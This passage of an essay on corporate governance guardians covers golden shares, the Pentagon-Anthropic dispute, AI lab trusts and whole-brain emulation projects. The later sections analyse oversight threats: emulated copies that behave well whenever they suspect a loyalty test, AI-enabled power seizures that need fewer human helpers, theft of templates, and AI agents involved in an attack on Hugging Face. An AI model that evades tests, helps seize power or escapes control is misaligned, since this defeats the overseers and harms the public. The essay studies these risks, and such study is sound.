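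In January 2026, U.S. Steel's chief executive, David Burritt, denied that Trump had vetoed anything and said the company had recently restarted a blast furnace at Granite City because customers wanted more steel. He also claimed that nothing in the golden share "prevents us from doing what we want to do" (CBS News, *CEO David Burritt says U.S. Steel "absolutely" still an American company*), but conceded that he would need approval to close a plant.

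The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. In a statement quoted by Transport Topics, the White House referred to "the threat" of using the share. If Burritt changed course after Lutnick's message, Trump never had to sign a veto. Better demand might have saved the works a few months later anyway, but it does not explain why the company reversed itself within weeks. Burritt also has reason to stay on good terms with the administration, whose tariffs on imported steel he called a "game changer" in the same interview.

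By June 2026 this informal approach had become normal. In CBS News' *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"*, Lutnick said the government had used the share "a little bit", then suggested it had not needed to because both sides mostly agreed. He described his policy as "noses in, fingers out" and said Burritt could phone him or the president when something came up.

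The workers gained from the intervention at Granite City, and their union may gain more because it began negotiating a new contract in 2026 with some protection against plant closures already in place. But Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026) points out that the company may still move jobs to non-union U.S. plants, which was one of the union's main fears. Alvin Velazquez, a law professor at Indiana University, told Bloomberg Law, which first published the article, that the share would help workers under a consistently pro-union president but was otherwise "a wild card".

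### Would the U.S. Steel share pass the European test?

European law doesn't apply to U.S. Steel, but the four conditions are a good way to judge how much discretion the golden share gives its holder. The share would probably meet only part of the first condition. A country can reasonably want to make steel for its own warships, and a European court might accept that as a matter of public security. The share's power over the company's name would be harder to justify, because the name seems unlikely to affect anyone's safety.

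Proportionality is a bigger problem. The Belgian minister could object to the sale of a pipeline, whereas U.S. Steel needs written permission in advance for a wide range of business decisions. However, the restrictions on plant closures have end dates, and Nippon Steel accepted the terms instead of abandoning the purchase, both of which count in the golden share's favour.

The share would most likely fail the requirement for objective criteria, for the same reason as the French one. The charter lists the decisions that need consent but not the conditions under which the company can expect to get it. U.S. Steel said in June 2025 that the full national security agreement was not public, so outsiders could not check it for criteria either.

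Nobody has asked a court to review a refusal. American law shields a president's own decisions about foreign takeovers from most judicial review, but it is unclear how far judges would extend that protection to decisions about consent under a company's charter. In practice they may never have to decide, because a chief executive who drops a plan after a phone call has no written refusal to challenge.

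### ByteDance: one per cent and a board seat

China has used small shareholdings to similar effect. In April 2021 a state-linked company, WangTouZhongWen (Beijing) Technology, took 1 per cent of a Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the creator of TikTok. The subsidiary held licences for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and for the news app Toutiao. The new shareholder's backers included a fund that China's internet regulator had helped set up.

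The 1 per cent stake came with the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors, though a stake that small normally can't elect any. The seat went to Wu Shugang, an official who had worked for the internet regulator. According to press reports based on the subsidiary's charter, he has a say in strategy, mergers and executive pay, and influence over who supervises content. ByteDance has said that the stake relates to its Chinese licences and has no effect on its business outside China.

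Much less is known about how Wu has used these powers. Outsiders can't see the board's minutes, so they don't know whether he has blocked a plan, changed one by objecting, or only passed on information. Other directors might also drop an idea before a meeting because they expect him to dislike it, and the minutes would not show that.

It is also unclear how much power the stake added. In 2018, three years before the state had any share in the subsidiary, regulators ordered ByteDance to close its popular joke app, Neihan Duanzi. The founder, Zhang Yiming, publicly apologised and promised to increase the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. A director can learn of plans earlier than a regulator and stop them more quietly, but the Chinese state could already make ByteDance obey without a director.

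### How the Pentagon pressed Anthropic without a share

The United States government had no veto share in Anthropic when the two fell out in February 2026. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the defence department and was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks. It refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department demanded "all lawful use", according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

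When Anthropic would not agree, Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced on 27 February that they would remove it from the government's supply chain. Four days later Hegseth formally found that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk". His department ordered its own offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work. He relied on two laws that let the government exclude risky suppliers, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

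Anthropic won the first case. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled that one of the laws covered sabotage by an adversary, not a supplier openly enforcing the limits in its contract. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the judge also found the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The court permanently barred the government from enforcing that designation, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

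On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on the second law, by two votes to one. That law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted, even if Anthropic had no bad intentions. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges also found that the department had acted because contract talks had failed, not because Anthropic had spoken out. The ban covers defence work, not the whole federal government.

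Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer argues that this reading of the law could reach far beyond AI, and asks whether a logistics company would also be a supply chain risk if it refused to send its staff into a war zone without protection. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, contends that the dispute could not have taken this form in Europe.

The ban could still be overturned. Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged them to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

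The government pressured Anthropic but did not capture it, because it never gained control of the company and Anthropic did not give up its limits. But the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders' share did not protect Anthropic, because they only determine who runs the company, and the department could punish it regardless of who was in charge.

### State investors in AI laboratories

Public accounts of that dispute describe a demand about contract terms, not shares. However, state-owned funds did invest in AI laboratories in 2026. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, co-led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February, and MGX, a fund backed by Abu Dhabi, also took part.

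A sovereign fund that buys ordinary stock does not hold a golden share. None of the five share classes in Anthropic's prospectus gives a government a veto, and only the OpenAI Foundation holds OpenAI's Class N stock. So no state appears to hold a golden share in either company, though a government could have asked for one privately and been refused.

The American government has shown it is willing to invest in technology companies. Fortune (2025) reports that an $8.9 billion deal made it the largest shareholder in the chipmaker Intel. That stake is almost the reverse of the one in U.S. Steel, because it is worth a great deal but the government agreed to take no board seat and to vote with Intel's directors on most matters.

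### Protection from buyers and exposure to governments

A golden share protects a company well against a buyer whom the government dislikes. A foreign company can outbid every other investor in Rolls-Royce and still not get past the 15 per cent limit. The state also has advantages over a trust with five members. It does not need the money, so a bidder can't buy its consent as easily as a private shareholder's, and it will still exist when the founders have died.

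The protection is weaker when the government likes the buyer or has something to gain from the sale. BP was British, popular with ministers and willing to spend money in Scotland. A company's purpose may also matter less to a government than jobs or votes. The government was unlikely to lose an election over Jaguar's articles of association, and Lawson and Ridley had no duty to protect any purpose beyond the national interest as they saw it.

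The greater danger comes from a government that wants to use the company for its own purposes. If the Pentagon had held a share like the one in U.S. Steel when Anthropic refused its terms, it would already have had a director on the board, and it could have withheld consent to an acquisition or a move abroad until Anthropic changed its mind. It would also have had less need to justify its actions, because a company whose charter requires the president's consent has accepted much of his discretion in advance. Anthropic could fight the supply-chain measures because the Pentagon had to act under laws that set conditions, and a judge in California found that it had not met them.

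A golden share adds to a government's other powers and does not replace them. U.S. Steel gave Trump a veto and still depends on him for tariffs. A defender of golden shares could reply that states will press important companies whatever their charters contain, so it is better to have the state's powers written down. This argument has some merit, since a company under the Belgian rules would know what the minister could object to, how long he had and which court could overrule him.

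The case for a narrow share is therefore much stronger than the case for a broad one. A veto over foreign takeovers, with a deadline, written reasons and a right of appeal, gives a government far fewer opportunities to run the company than general consent rights over plants, investment and suppliers do. Even a narrow share does not stop the government that holds it from using the company for its own purposes.

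## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Ministers, trustees and foundation boards hold very different powers, but the same six questions apply to all of them. In the table, "itself" means the guardian's own members decide, and "none known" means there is no public record of any.

| Company and guardian | Who appoints it | Who can remove it | Who can change the charter | Who supplies money, staff and computing | Who can enforce the purpose | When it said no |
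|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI in 2023: nonprofit board | Itself | Itself | Itself | Microsoft, other investors, 700 staff | Attorneys general | Dismissed the chief executive, then gave way |
| OpenAI since 2025: Foundation | Itself | Itself | Needs its consent, after notice to two states | Investors, cloud firms, staff | Attorneys general | Delayed two models, by its own account |
| Anthropic: benefit trust | Itself | Itself | Founders with employees, on one reading | Investors, Amazon, Google, staff | Company and large stockholders (2023 terms) | None known |
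| Novo Nordisk: foundation | Itself, plus three employee seats | Itself, or the state for misconduct | Needs state consent to give up control | Company profits, own reserves | Danish Business Authority | Replaced most of the company's board |
| Bosch: voting partnership | Itself | No known outsider | Itself, with 93% of votes | Company profits | None known | None known |
| Hershey: school trust | Itself | State pressure has forced exits | Courts and legislature | Dividends | Attorney general | State stopped the sale it wanted |
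| Patagonia: purpose trust | Chouinard family | Chouinard family | Needs its consent | Company profits | The Protector | None known |
| Organically Grown: stewardship trust | Five groups of voters | The same voters | Whole committee and enforcer | Profits, lenders, preferred investors | The enforcer | None known |
| Ben & Jerry's: independent board | Itself, until the parent stepped in | Parent, through disputed rules | Parent, in practice | Parent | Directors, on a few claims | Lost over Israel, then lost its seats |
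| Britoil, Jaguar, Rolls-Royce: ministers | Government | Government | Needs their consent | Private owners | None known | Waived twice, untested at Rolls-Royce |
| U.S. Steel: president | Voters | Voters or Congress | Needs his consent | Nippon Steel, customers | Unclear | Company reversed a plant decision after a threat |
| ByteDance subsidiary: state-linked shareholder | State bodies | State bodies | Not public | ByteDance | Not public | Not public |

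### Special shares and percentages

OpenAI's Foundation, Anthropic's trust, the Novo Nordisk Foundation and the Hershey trust all hold a class of shares with extra or exclusive voting rights. None of them owns most of its company's capital, and no outside buyer has taken control from any of them.

Ben & Jerry's independent directors had seats but no such shares. On paper, only a majority of the independent directors could remove one of them. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, describe how the parent got around this rule. It changed the bylaws to limit service to nine years, including years already served, which disqualified the chair and two others. It then required the remaining independent directors to sign its code of conduct, and they resigned instead.

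Control based on a percentage of shares can also last. Lower Saxony has kept its veto at Volkswagen with about a fifth of the shares. None of these guardians ever lost a majority through dilution, so the case for special shares is based more on calculations of how dilution would reduce a holding than on examples of guardians losing control that way.

A special share protects its holder's control from others, but it gives the holder no reason to keep that control or refuse an offer. Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield kept control of Ben & Jerry's through a second class of stock after it went public in 1984, but Unilever bought the company in 2000, after the share price had fallen by nearly half from its peak. Hershey's trustees looked for a buyer themselves, and the British government gave up its veto over Jaguar before anyone had bid.

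### Winning the vote and losing the company

OpenAI's board in 2023 is the clearest case of a guardian that held all the votes but controlled few of the resources. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (*Harvard Law Review*, 2025) quotes Altman telling an interviewer, five months before the board dismissed him, that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers.

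Ben & Jerry's board had the same problem on a smaller scale. It had authority over the social mission, but Unilever appointed the chief executive, who managed all the staff. When the board decided in 2021 to end sales in the occupied territories, the chief executive had a sentence added to the announcement on the company's website, promising that the brand would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The directors objected, but they didn't control the website and had to send their own version to NBC.

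The same board may have won an earlier dispute. It said in a lawsuit that it had objected in 2008 to the closure of a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and that Unilever had kept the factory open. If so, a guardian without money or staff can still win when the other side has little to lose by giving way. Unilever probably didn't think closing one factory was worth a public quarrel, whereas the Israeli decision exposed it to boycotts and lawsuits.

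### Guardians chosen by the people they oversee

The Chouinards lead Patagonia's trust and sit on its board, former managers are prominent in Bosch's voting partnership, and most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Anthropic chose its first trustees. Apart from the two delays at OpenAI, there is no public record of any of these guardians refusing the company something important. They may be deferring to the people they owe their seats to, or they may agree with them.

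Independence may also take a long time to develop. Ben & Jerry's first independent directors came from the company's old board, and for two decades they and their successors settled their differences with Unilever in private. The board broke openly with Unilever in 2021, three years after Anuradha Mittal became chair.

Novo Nordisk is a partial exception. Lars Rebien Sørensen had run the company for 16 years, so he was hardly an outsider, but he overruled its board. His seat at the foundation didn't depend on the directors he removed, which probably mattered more than his background.

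Sørensen's case also weakens one of the *Harvard Law Review* chapter's arguments about Anthropic. Research on industrial foundations suggests they do best when their directors think of themselves as the company's owners. The chapter argues that Anthropic's trustees probably won't, partly because they serve one-year terms. But the Novo Nordisk Foundation's board members also serve one-year terms, and Sørensen behaved very much like an owner. Whether colleagues usually renew a member's term seems to matter more than the term's formal length.

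### Officials as enforcers

Public officials have had more success enforcing a company's purpose than private parties have. Two attorneys general helped keep OpenAI's nonprofit in control, and Pennsylvania's attorney general pushed through reforms at the Hershey trust. On 18 May 2026, a federal jury ruled against Elon Musk in his case against OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). Ben & Jerry's former directors have lost most of their claims.

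Officials also pursue aims of their own. Pennsylvania's attorney general was running for governor when he blocked the Hershey sale, and California's first condition for OpenAI was that it keep its headquarters in the state. British ministers bargained for jobs in Glasgow, and the White House intervened for a steelworks in Illinois.

Public shareholders can be just as political. By 2021 more than 30 American states had laws against doing business with or investing in companies that boycott Israel. After the Ben & Jerry's announcement, at least six of these states ordered their pension funds to sell their Unilever securities. New York's fund held $111 million of Unilever shares.

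Denmark's authority has mostly avoided this problem by leaving business judgements alone, including bad ones.

### What Novo Nordisk's foundation had that OpenAI's board lacked

The Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced most of a large listed company's board and kept its own power, possibly because it had a 28 per cent economic stake in the company and large outside investments. OpenAI's nonprofit had only a claim on profits above the investors' caps, which provided no income in November 2023. But a stake alone doesn't seem to be enough, since the Hershey trust owned about a third of its company and still could not sell it.

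A second possible reason is that Novo Nordisk was profitable. It could pay its staff without a new investment round, while OpenAI was still waiting for most of Microsoft's latest commitment.

The third difference is that Novo Nordisk's staff did not threaten to leave. The company was cutting jobs, so its employees had little bargaining power, and no rival had offered to hire them all. At OpenAI, the staff's threat to leave forced the board to give way, so this difference explains the most about why the outcomes differed.

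A deeper cause may be that the foundation was not asking anyone to give up money for a principle. Fried and Reiter distinguish Novo Nordisk and Hershey from OpenAI for a similar reason. They argue that the first two companies' controlling bodies have missions so closely aligned with investors' interests that severe conflict cannot arise.

That argument fits Hershey less well. In 2002, the trustees and the other shareholders both stood to gain from a sale, until the state stopped it and rewrote the trustees' duties. A guardian's interests can therefore diverge from investors' when someone else changes the rules.

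Novo Nordisk and OpenAI differed in all these respects at once, so the comparison can't establish how much each one mattered.

### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" in 2017 for the way listed companies lose their social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a clean company and plans to make it more profitable by polluting. Each small shareholder knows that his decision won't determine the outcome, so he feels little responsibility for the pollution and sells. The directors expect this, so they adopt the dirty policy first to keep the bidder away.

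The *Harvard Law Review* chapter argues that AI companies have protected themselves against the wrong groups. OpenAI and Anthropic limited shareholders' power but gave equity to employees and cloud suppliers. The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders" because they have an investor's interest in profit and can also cripple the company by leaving.

Equity changes which risks an employee wants the company to take. A plan might have an even chance of tripling the company's value or destroying it. An engineer who has only a salary could lose her job and would gain little from success. If she also holds $1 million in shares, their expected value under the plan is $1.5 million, and another laboratory would probably hire her if the plan failed.

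The chapter suggests giving staff more shares if the company meets safety goals, usually over three years. It concedes that safety is hard to measure and that some harms may appear much later. It also suggests issuing bonds that the company need not repay if it keeps to its social goals, so that abandoning those goals would cost shareholders money. Few investors may want to buy such bonds.

This theory explains the defeat of OpenAI's board well, although the chapter says it can "only speculate" about what happened. It is less convincing as a general forecast. At Ben & Jerry's the pressure came from the owner, and at Jaguar the minister gave up his veto without pressure from staff who held shares. Anthropic's weaker promise to pause looks like drift, but competition could explain it without demands from employees. OpenAI's staff still held valuable equity in 2026 when the company shelved a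 new model after safety tests.

Fan and Nguyen also point out that nobody knows how to measure progress towards "benefiting humanity". A company could drift far from that goal before anyone could prove it to a judge. OpenAI's promise to report each year on its mission has the same weakness. The Grunin Center found that the agreement specifies no measures and no outside benchmark.

Fan and Nguyen want the law to require a safety committee on the board of every AI startup. OpenAI has one, but outsiders don't know whether anyone warned the committee before the attack on Hugging Face. A law requiring these committees would therefore also need to require companies to inform them.

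### Guardians who do too much

Drift theories predict that guardians will give way to commercial pressure. Fried and Reiter worry instead about guardians who choose their own successors. These guardians answer to nobody and gain nothing from serving the mission well, so they may both harm investors and defeat their own purpose, which the paper calls "double trouble".

Ben & Jerry's is their best example. The directors wanted to stop selling the ice cream in the occupied territories, and the Israeli licence was due to expire at the end of 2022. Unilever instead gave the licensee permanent rights to sell it there and in Israel under its Hebrew and Arabic names. Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion around the time of the boycott announcement, but it had just published disappointing results, so the boycott can't explain the whole fall.

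OpenAI is a weaker example. Its board endangered the investors' money, and several safety-minded researchers later left to found possible competitors. Whether that made AI more dangerous is much harder to judge than whether a shop still sells ice cream. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

The paper contrasts these two companies with Anthropic, whose investors could remove the trust's powers through a "kill switch". The paper came out in May 2026, before Anthropic created the founders' share. Zvi Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that the switch has since passed to the founders and employees. If he is right, it protects investors less than Fried and Reiter supposed.

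They also argue that one careful company does little good if its rivals take the business it turns down. The Pentagon's dealings with AI companies in 2026 partly support this. Anthropic refused the terms it was offered, and OpenAI signed its own contract, which it says has stronger safeguards than the one Anthropic was negotiating. Both are public benefit corporations, and the Grunin Center concludes that this legal form was not a constraint.

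Neither theory predicts how customers reacted. Removals of the ChatGPT app rose by 295 per cent, and Anthropic's Claude became the most downloaded AI app. Commercial pressure can sometimes favour a company that refuses, at least for a few days.

### Few tests and famous companies

Only three of these guardians clearly defied powerful opponents over something important in a dispute whose outcome is known. OpenAI's board and Ben & Jerry's directors lost, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation won. If every guardian had an even chance of winning, there would be a 50% chance of at least two losses in three disputes. The record is therefore consistent with guardians being either fairly strong or very weak.

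These companies are also a poor sample because most became well known through a scandal, a lawsuit or an unusual founder. The Grunin Center could verify nearly 7,000 benefit corporations in 13 American jurisdictions but found no comprehensive public list in Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated. Nobody knows how many of these companies have kept to their purpose.

A guardian's successful refusal is especially easy to miss when it happens quietly. The public knows the details of the Waterbury dispute largely because Ben & Jerry's board described it in a complaint against Unilever 14 years later. If the two sides had stayed on good terms, the refusal might have left hardly any trace.

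## How an emulation project differs from these companies

Unlike the employees in all these cases, an emulation project's workers might hold several jobs at once, work faster than the directors who oversee them, and leave a duplicate behind when they go to a rival. They might also be unable to sue if the project mistreated them.

Nobody has emulated a human brain, so nearly everything written about these differences is argument. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) warn that a theoretical technology invites speculation and untestable claims. Their roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*, grew out of an Oxford workshop. They think copyable brains could have an immense economic impact, but the workshop left social and economic questions for later.

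### Copying the staff

Suppose the 30 or so OpenAI employees who did not sign the letter against the board in 2023 had been emulations. The board could have started 20 more copies of each and had 600 extra workers the same day, all of whom already knew the code. It would still have lacked some skills that only the signers had.

Altman could have used the same method against the board if he had controlled the templates. Copying therefore helps whoever controls the templates and the computers when a dispute begins, and the human staff lose most of their influence over both sides.

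Replacing staff with emulations will be expensive at first. Schons estimates that the simplest human emulation would need 20,000 processors, so replacing the 670 people who signed the letter would take more than 13 million. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a generic emulation, which behaves and learns like some human being, from an individual one, which keeps most of a particular person's memories and skills. An employer who wants to copy a loyal worker needs an individual emulation, which will probably come later.

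Copying also causes problems for any charter that depends on counting people. Employees help to elect Organically Grown's stewardship committee, for example. If an emulation company had 200 human employees and gave every worker, human or emulated, one vote, a manager who started 300 copies of himself would control 60 per cent of the votes. Anthropic's founders' share is meant to lapse when too few founders remain, but it might never lapse if an emulation of a dead founder counted as that founder. No court has had to decide whether an emulation would count.

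### Shulman's superorganism argument

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that competition would favour groups of copies that act almost as one. He calls such a group a superorganism if each member is willing to sacrifice itself, usually by being deleted, for the group's shared aims.

Shulman first argues that an employer could raise productivity by saving an emulation's state when it was rested and focused, starting a copy from that state for each short task, and deleting the copy afterwards to free the computer for the next one. He thinks this could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. Employers could also train thousands of copies in different ways and build the next template from the best performers. These methods need workers who don't mind being deleted, because others would try to escape.

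Shulman takes the next step of the argument from the economist Robin Hanson. If copies earn more than their computers cost, employers will make more of them until wages fall to the cost of the hardware. At that point, even a modest advantage lets one lineage of copies outbid the others for computers. Lineages that refuse deletion can no longer pay for the computers they run on, and superorganisms come to dominate unless a government, or several acting together, prevents it.

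Loyalty is the part of the argument that matters most for ownership. An employer could test a saved emulation with psychological tests and staged situations, and inspect its software. The employer would then copy only a version that passed, and delete each copy before experience changed its values. Shulman argues that a state could staff its army, bureaucracy and police with copies of one saved person, and perhaps assign one copy to watch each of the other residents. The state could use these copies to enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny.

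A company's executives could fill its engineering, security and compliance posts with copies of one person. Many charters rely on somebody on the staff to refuse an improper order or report it to the guardian. If every post went to a copy, the guardian would depend on the conscience of one person whom the executives had chosen and tested for obedience.

Shulman calls his paper a very brief sketch. It was published by the Singularity Institute, which Hanson describes in his blog reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, as dedicated to the idea that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world. That is a reason to check each step of the argument carefully, but not to dismiss it.

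### Why copies might not stay loyal

Deleting a copy and restarting from a saved version protects the worker's loyalty but erases what it has learned. A security guard could start afresh every morning, but a chief engineer has to remember last month's decisions. Shulman suggests saving a new version after the worker has learned something. But that version also contains the experiences that might have changed its values, so the employer would have to test it again.

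Copies of an ambitious executive might also compete with one another if he wants to run the company himself, because each copy will want the top job. They can cooperate if he wants the company to succeed whoever runs it. Shulman needs people who care about the group more than about their own survival, and his evidence that such people exist is weak. He cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. He concedes that the survey did not ask about copies that run side by side, and accepting a view in a survey is also much easier than agreeing to be deleted.

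The tests might miss things too. A tester would have to know how a network of neurons produces loyalty to read someone's loyalty from the software. Sandberg and Bostrom think a project could emulate a brain without this understanding, so a working emulation might be as hard to read as a living brain. Staged situations look more promising. A tester could offer the same bribe to a thousand copies, each meeting it for the first time. No employer today can do this. But a clever copy that knew about such tests might behave well whenever it suspected one.

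An early emulation might also learn differently from the person it is based on, or have different moods, because neuroscientists know much less about how synapses change over hours and days than about how neurons fire. Sandberg and Bostrom add that noise and chaos could make emulations of the same brain behave differently from one another, though within the normal range for that person.

If the tests missed a scruple in the template, every copy would have it. Five hundred copies of one accountant might all refuse a fraudulent instruction within an hour, while 500 different accountants would first have to find out what the others thought. The executives could then delete the copies and restore a version saved before the accountant saw the instruction.

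Shulman's argument is therefore strongest for short, routine work that needs little memory, and weaker for senior posts, where a company needs people who remember and learn.

### Seizing power with fewer helpers

Writers on AI-enabled coups make a related argument about states. Someone who wants to seize power normally needs soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom might refuse or warn others. If AI systems can do some of their work, a smaller group can succeed. The equivalent people in a company are the engineers who run the machines, the lawyers who file the documents and the guards who control entry to the building.

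People who control a company, like those who control a state, depend on the cooperation of others, as OpenAI's board found in 2023. The claim that software could replace that cooperation is still a forecast for both.

AI systems and emulations would also replace people differently. Developers can train an AI system to obey, although the training is imperfect. An emulation starts with a particular person's conscience, so a plotter must first find a willing person to scan. If an emulation needed 20,000 processors, ordinary AI systems would be much cheaper for most jobs. An emulation project's executives would therefore probably replace staff with AI systems long before they used emulations, and a charter that restricted only emulated workers would not cover that earlier danger.

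### When two weeks last nearly four years

An emulation could run faster than a living brain on a computer with enough capacity. At 100 times human speed, it would experience 100 days for each calendar day. If a charter requires 14 days' notice before the guardian can dismiss the chief executive, emulated staff running at that speed would have 1,400 days, or nearly four years, to prepare.

The Alcor Life Extension Foundation is an Arizona nonprofit that stores people at very low temperatures after death in the hope of reviving them. The rules of its trust show how slowly human guardians normally work. The trustees must meet at least once a quarter and receive 48 hours' notice of any special meeting (Alcor, 1997). The table converts these periods, and some from earlier cases, into the time an emulation would experience.

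| Rule or event | On the calendar | At 100 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a special meeting of Alcor's trustees | 48 hours | 200 days |
| OpenAI's board, from dismissing Altman to agreeing to his return | About 4 days | More than a year |
| Notice to the attorneys general before OpenAI's Foundation agrees to weaken its rights | 21 days | Nearly 6 years |
| Time between quarterly board meetings | 3 months | 25 years |
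| Ben & Jerry's second lawsuit, up to the ruling on who could sue | 21 months | 175 years |

A guardian that met every quarter would review a generation's work each time. Someone it approved for a job might change greatly before the next meeting. Courts would struggle even more. A judge can sometimes issue an emergency order within two days, usually to keep things as they are until a full hearing, but the emulations would have 200 days to change things before the order arrived.

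Several limits make this less extreme. Banks, customers and power companies would still work at human speed, and an emulation running 100 times faster would experience an hour's wait for a reply as about four days. Its advantage would be in planning, programming and bargaining with other emulations. Speed also costs money. If 20,000 processors run one human emulation at natural speed, running it 100 times faster would take about two million, assuming engineers could divide the work that finely. Sandberg and Bostrom expect early emulations to run at close to natural speed, so the problem would probably come later.

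OpenAI's AI agents are the closest real example. The company's staff had weeks to stop them before the attack on Hugging Face, so poor judgement seems to have mattered at least as much as the agents' speed.

A guardian could try to keep up by employing emulations of its own. Shulman proposes something similar for treaties between states that distrust each other, with each side contributing copies to joint inspection teams. Every member could raise the alarm independently, and the teams would regularly return to a saved state so that neither side could exploit what its inspectors had learned. A guardian's emulated inspectors could read every log as fast as the staff wrote it. But they would need computers, and if they ran on the project's machines, they would depend on the executives they were inspecting.

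### Templates that leave the building

A thief can copy a template and leave the original in place, so the project may not notice the theft. A vote can replace the directors or cancel a licence, and a court can order a company to correct its register of shareholders. Neither can make a stolen template stop working, because anyone with a copy and enough computers can run it.

How easily someone could carry off a template depends on how much biological detail it needs. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a human emulation that models the electrical behaviour of each part of a neuron would take up about 10,000 terabytes. That would fit on about 330 hard drives of 30 terabytes each, which a van could carry, or could be sent over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over nine days. If the emulation also had to track the concentrations of chemicals in the cells, it would take up 100 times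 as much space, and sending it over the same connection would take about two and a half years.

A thief would also need somewhere to run the template, and few buildings have 20,000 suitable processors to spare, so the most likely thieves at first are states and large technology companies. But a stolen copy does not wear out, so a thief could keep it for 20 years until computers were cheap enough. Shulman expects the temptation to steal to be unprecedented, because labour is a far larger part of most companies' costs than any software they now pirate.

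Encryption would help protect templates in storage. A project could split the key among five people so that unlocking a template required any three of them to cooperate. But the processors need the unlocked version to run a copy, which gives whoever operates the machines a chance to take it. Some chips can hide data from the operator, though the project would have to trust the chips' manufacturer.

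Novo Nordisk's foundation could replace the company's directors and expect the factories to remain, but directors removed from an emulation project might take the templates with them. The project's guardian therefore needs some control over machines and keys as well as votes.

A guardian with control of the keys and the power to delete every template could stop a thief or a dictator from using them, but it might also destroy the only remaining record of a person. Backup copies protect against that loss but give thieves more copies to steal.

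### Who can sue for people the law treats as dead

If a fund took over a project and ran ten thousand copies of one person as unpaid staff, the copies would be the main victims. The law might not let them sue, because no court has ruled on whether an emulation is a person or a company's property. The person they came from would probably be dead, because the established scanning methods work on preserved tissue.

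Cryonics organisations such as Alcor already deal with part of this problem, since they look after people whom the law treats as dead. According to Alcor, relatives used to pay for storage in instalments, and some organisations, though not Alcor, lost patients when this system failed. By 1991 Alcor had set aside nearly $1 million for its patients' care. Its directors worried that someone who sued Alcor might win that money, or that they might be tempted to spend it when funds were short.

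Creating a separate trust for Alcor's patients took almost eight years. The patients could not be its beneficiaries because they had no legal existence, so Alcor became the beneficiary on their behalf. The Patient Care Trust began in 1997 and became irrevocable in 1999. Its purpose is to pay for the patients' care until someone can revive them. The trustees and Alcor's directors can amend other terms by unanimous agreement, but they cannot change the purpose.

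Alcor's directors elect the five trustees. No trustee may work for Alcor, only one may be a director, and at least three must be relatives or companions of a patient. Alcor bills the trust for the patients' care, and the trustees can refuse any charge. If the two boards disagree, an arbitrator decides.

The directors can dismiss a trustee early only if they are unanimous, and they can dismiss no more than two in any 12 months. One trustee's term also normally ends each year, so united directors could fill three of the five seats, a majority, within about a year.

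Alcor has the right to enforce the trust. Gary Meade, a lawyer who was the trust's first chairperson, says that Alcor has an "absolute legal right" to make the trustees follow the agreement. But Alcor also spends the money. If its directors and the trustees agreed on an inflated bill, the patients could not object, and the agreement names nobody else who could. A state attorney general might be able to step in, as Pennsylvania's did at the Hershey trust. The patients' relatives among the trustees provide some protection, because they have a personal reason to object.

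Most of the money has since moved to a body that Alcor's directors control more closely. Alcor created a second trust in 2016, partly to protect the money better from lawsuits, and transferred more than $12 million to it in 2018. Its investments were worth about $16.4 million at the end of 2022. Under the operating agreement that Alcor (2017) adopted with the two trusts, three of the second trust's five trustees must be Alcor directors, which Alcor attributes to the rules for its tax status. Most decisions need three votes and the presence of at least one trustee from outside the board, but the three directors can meet and vote on their own to fill an empty seat.

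Alcor's own account gives no sign that anyone has misused the money, and the trust has kept it separate for decades. But the account also describes no serious dispute between the trustees and Alcor, so it is better evidence that such a trust can hold money than that its trustees would resist the organisation they pay.

Some people who plan to be preserved want an outsider to watch over them as well. *Functions of a Trust Protector During Biostasis*, by the lawyer Dedon (2006), describes a personal trust with a protector, whose role is much like that of a purpose trust's enforcer. If Alcor resisted moving a preserved couple to another organisation, the protector could use the trust's money to sue Alcor. Alcor's standard contract calls patients human remains, but it lets members name outside contacts who might help pay for their care or move them elsewhere.

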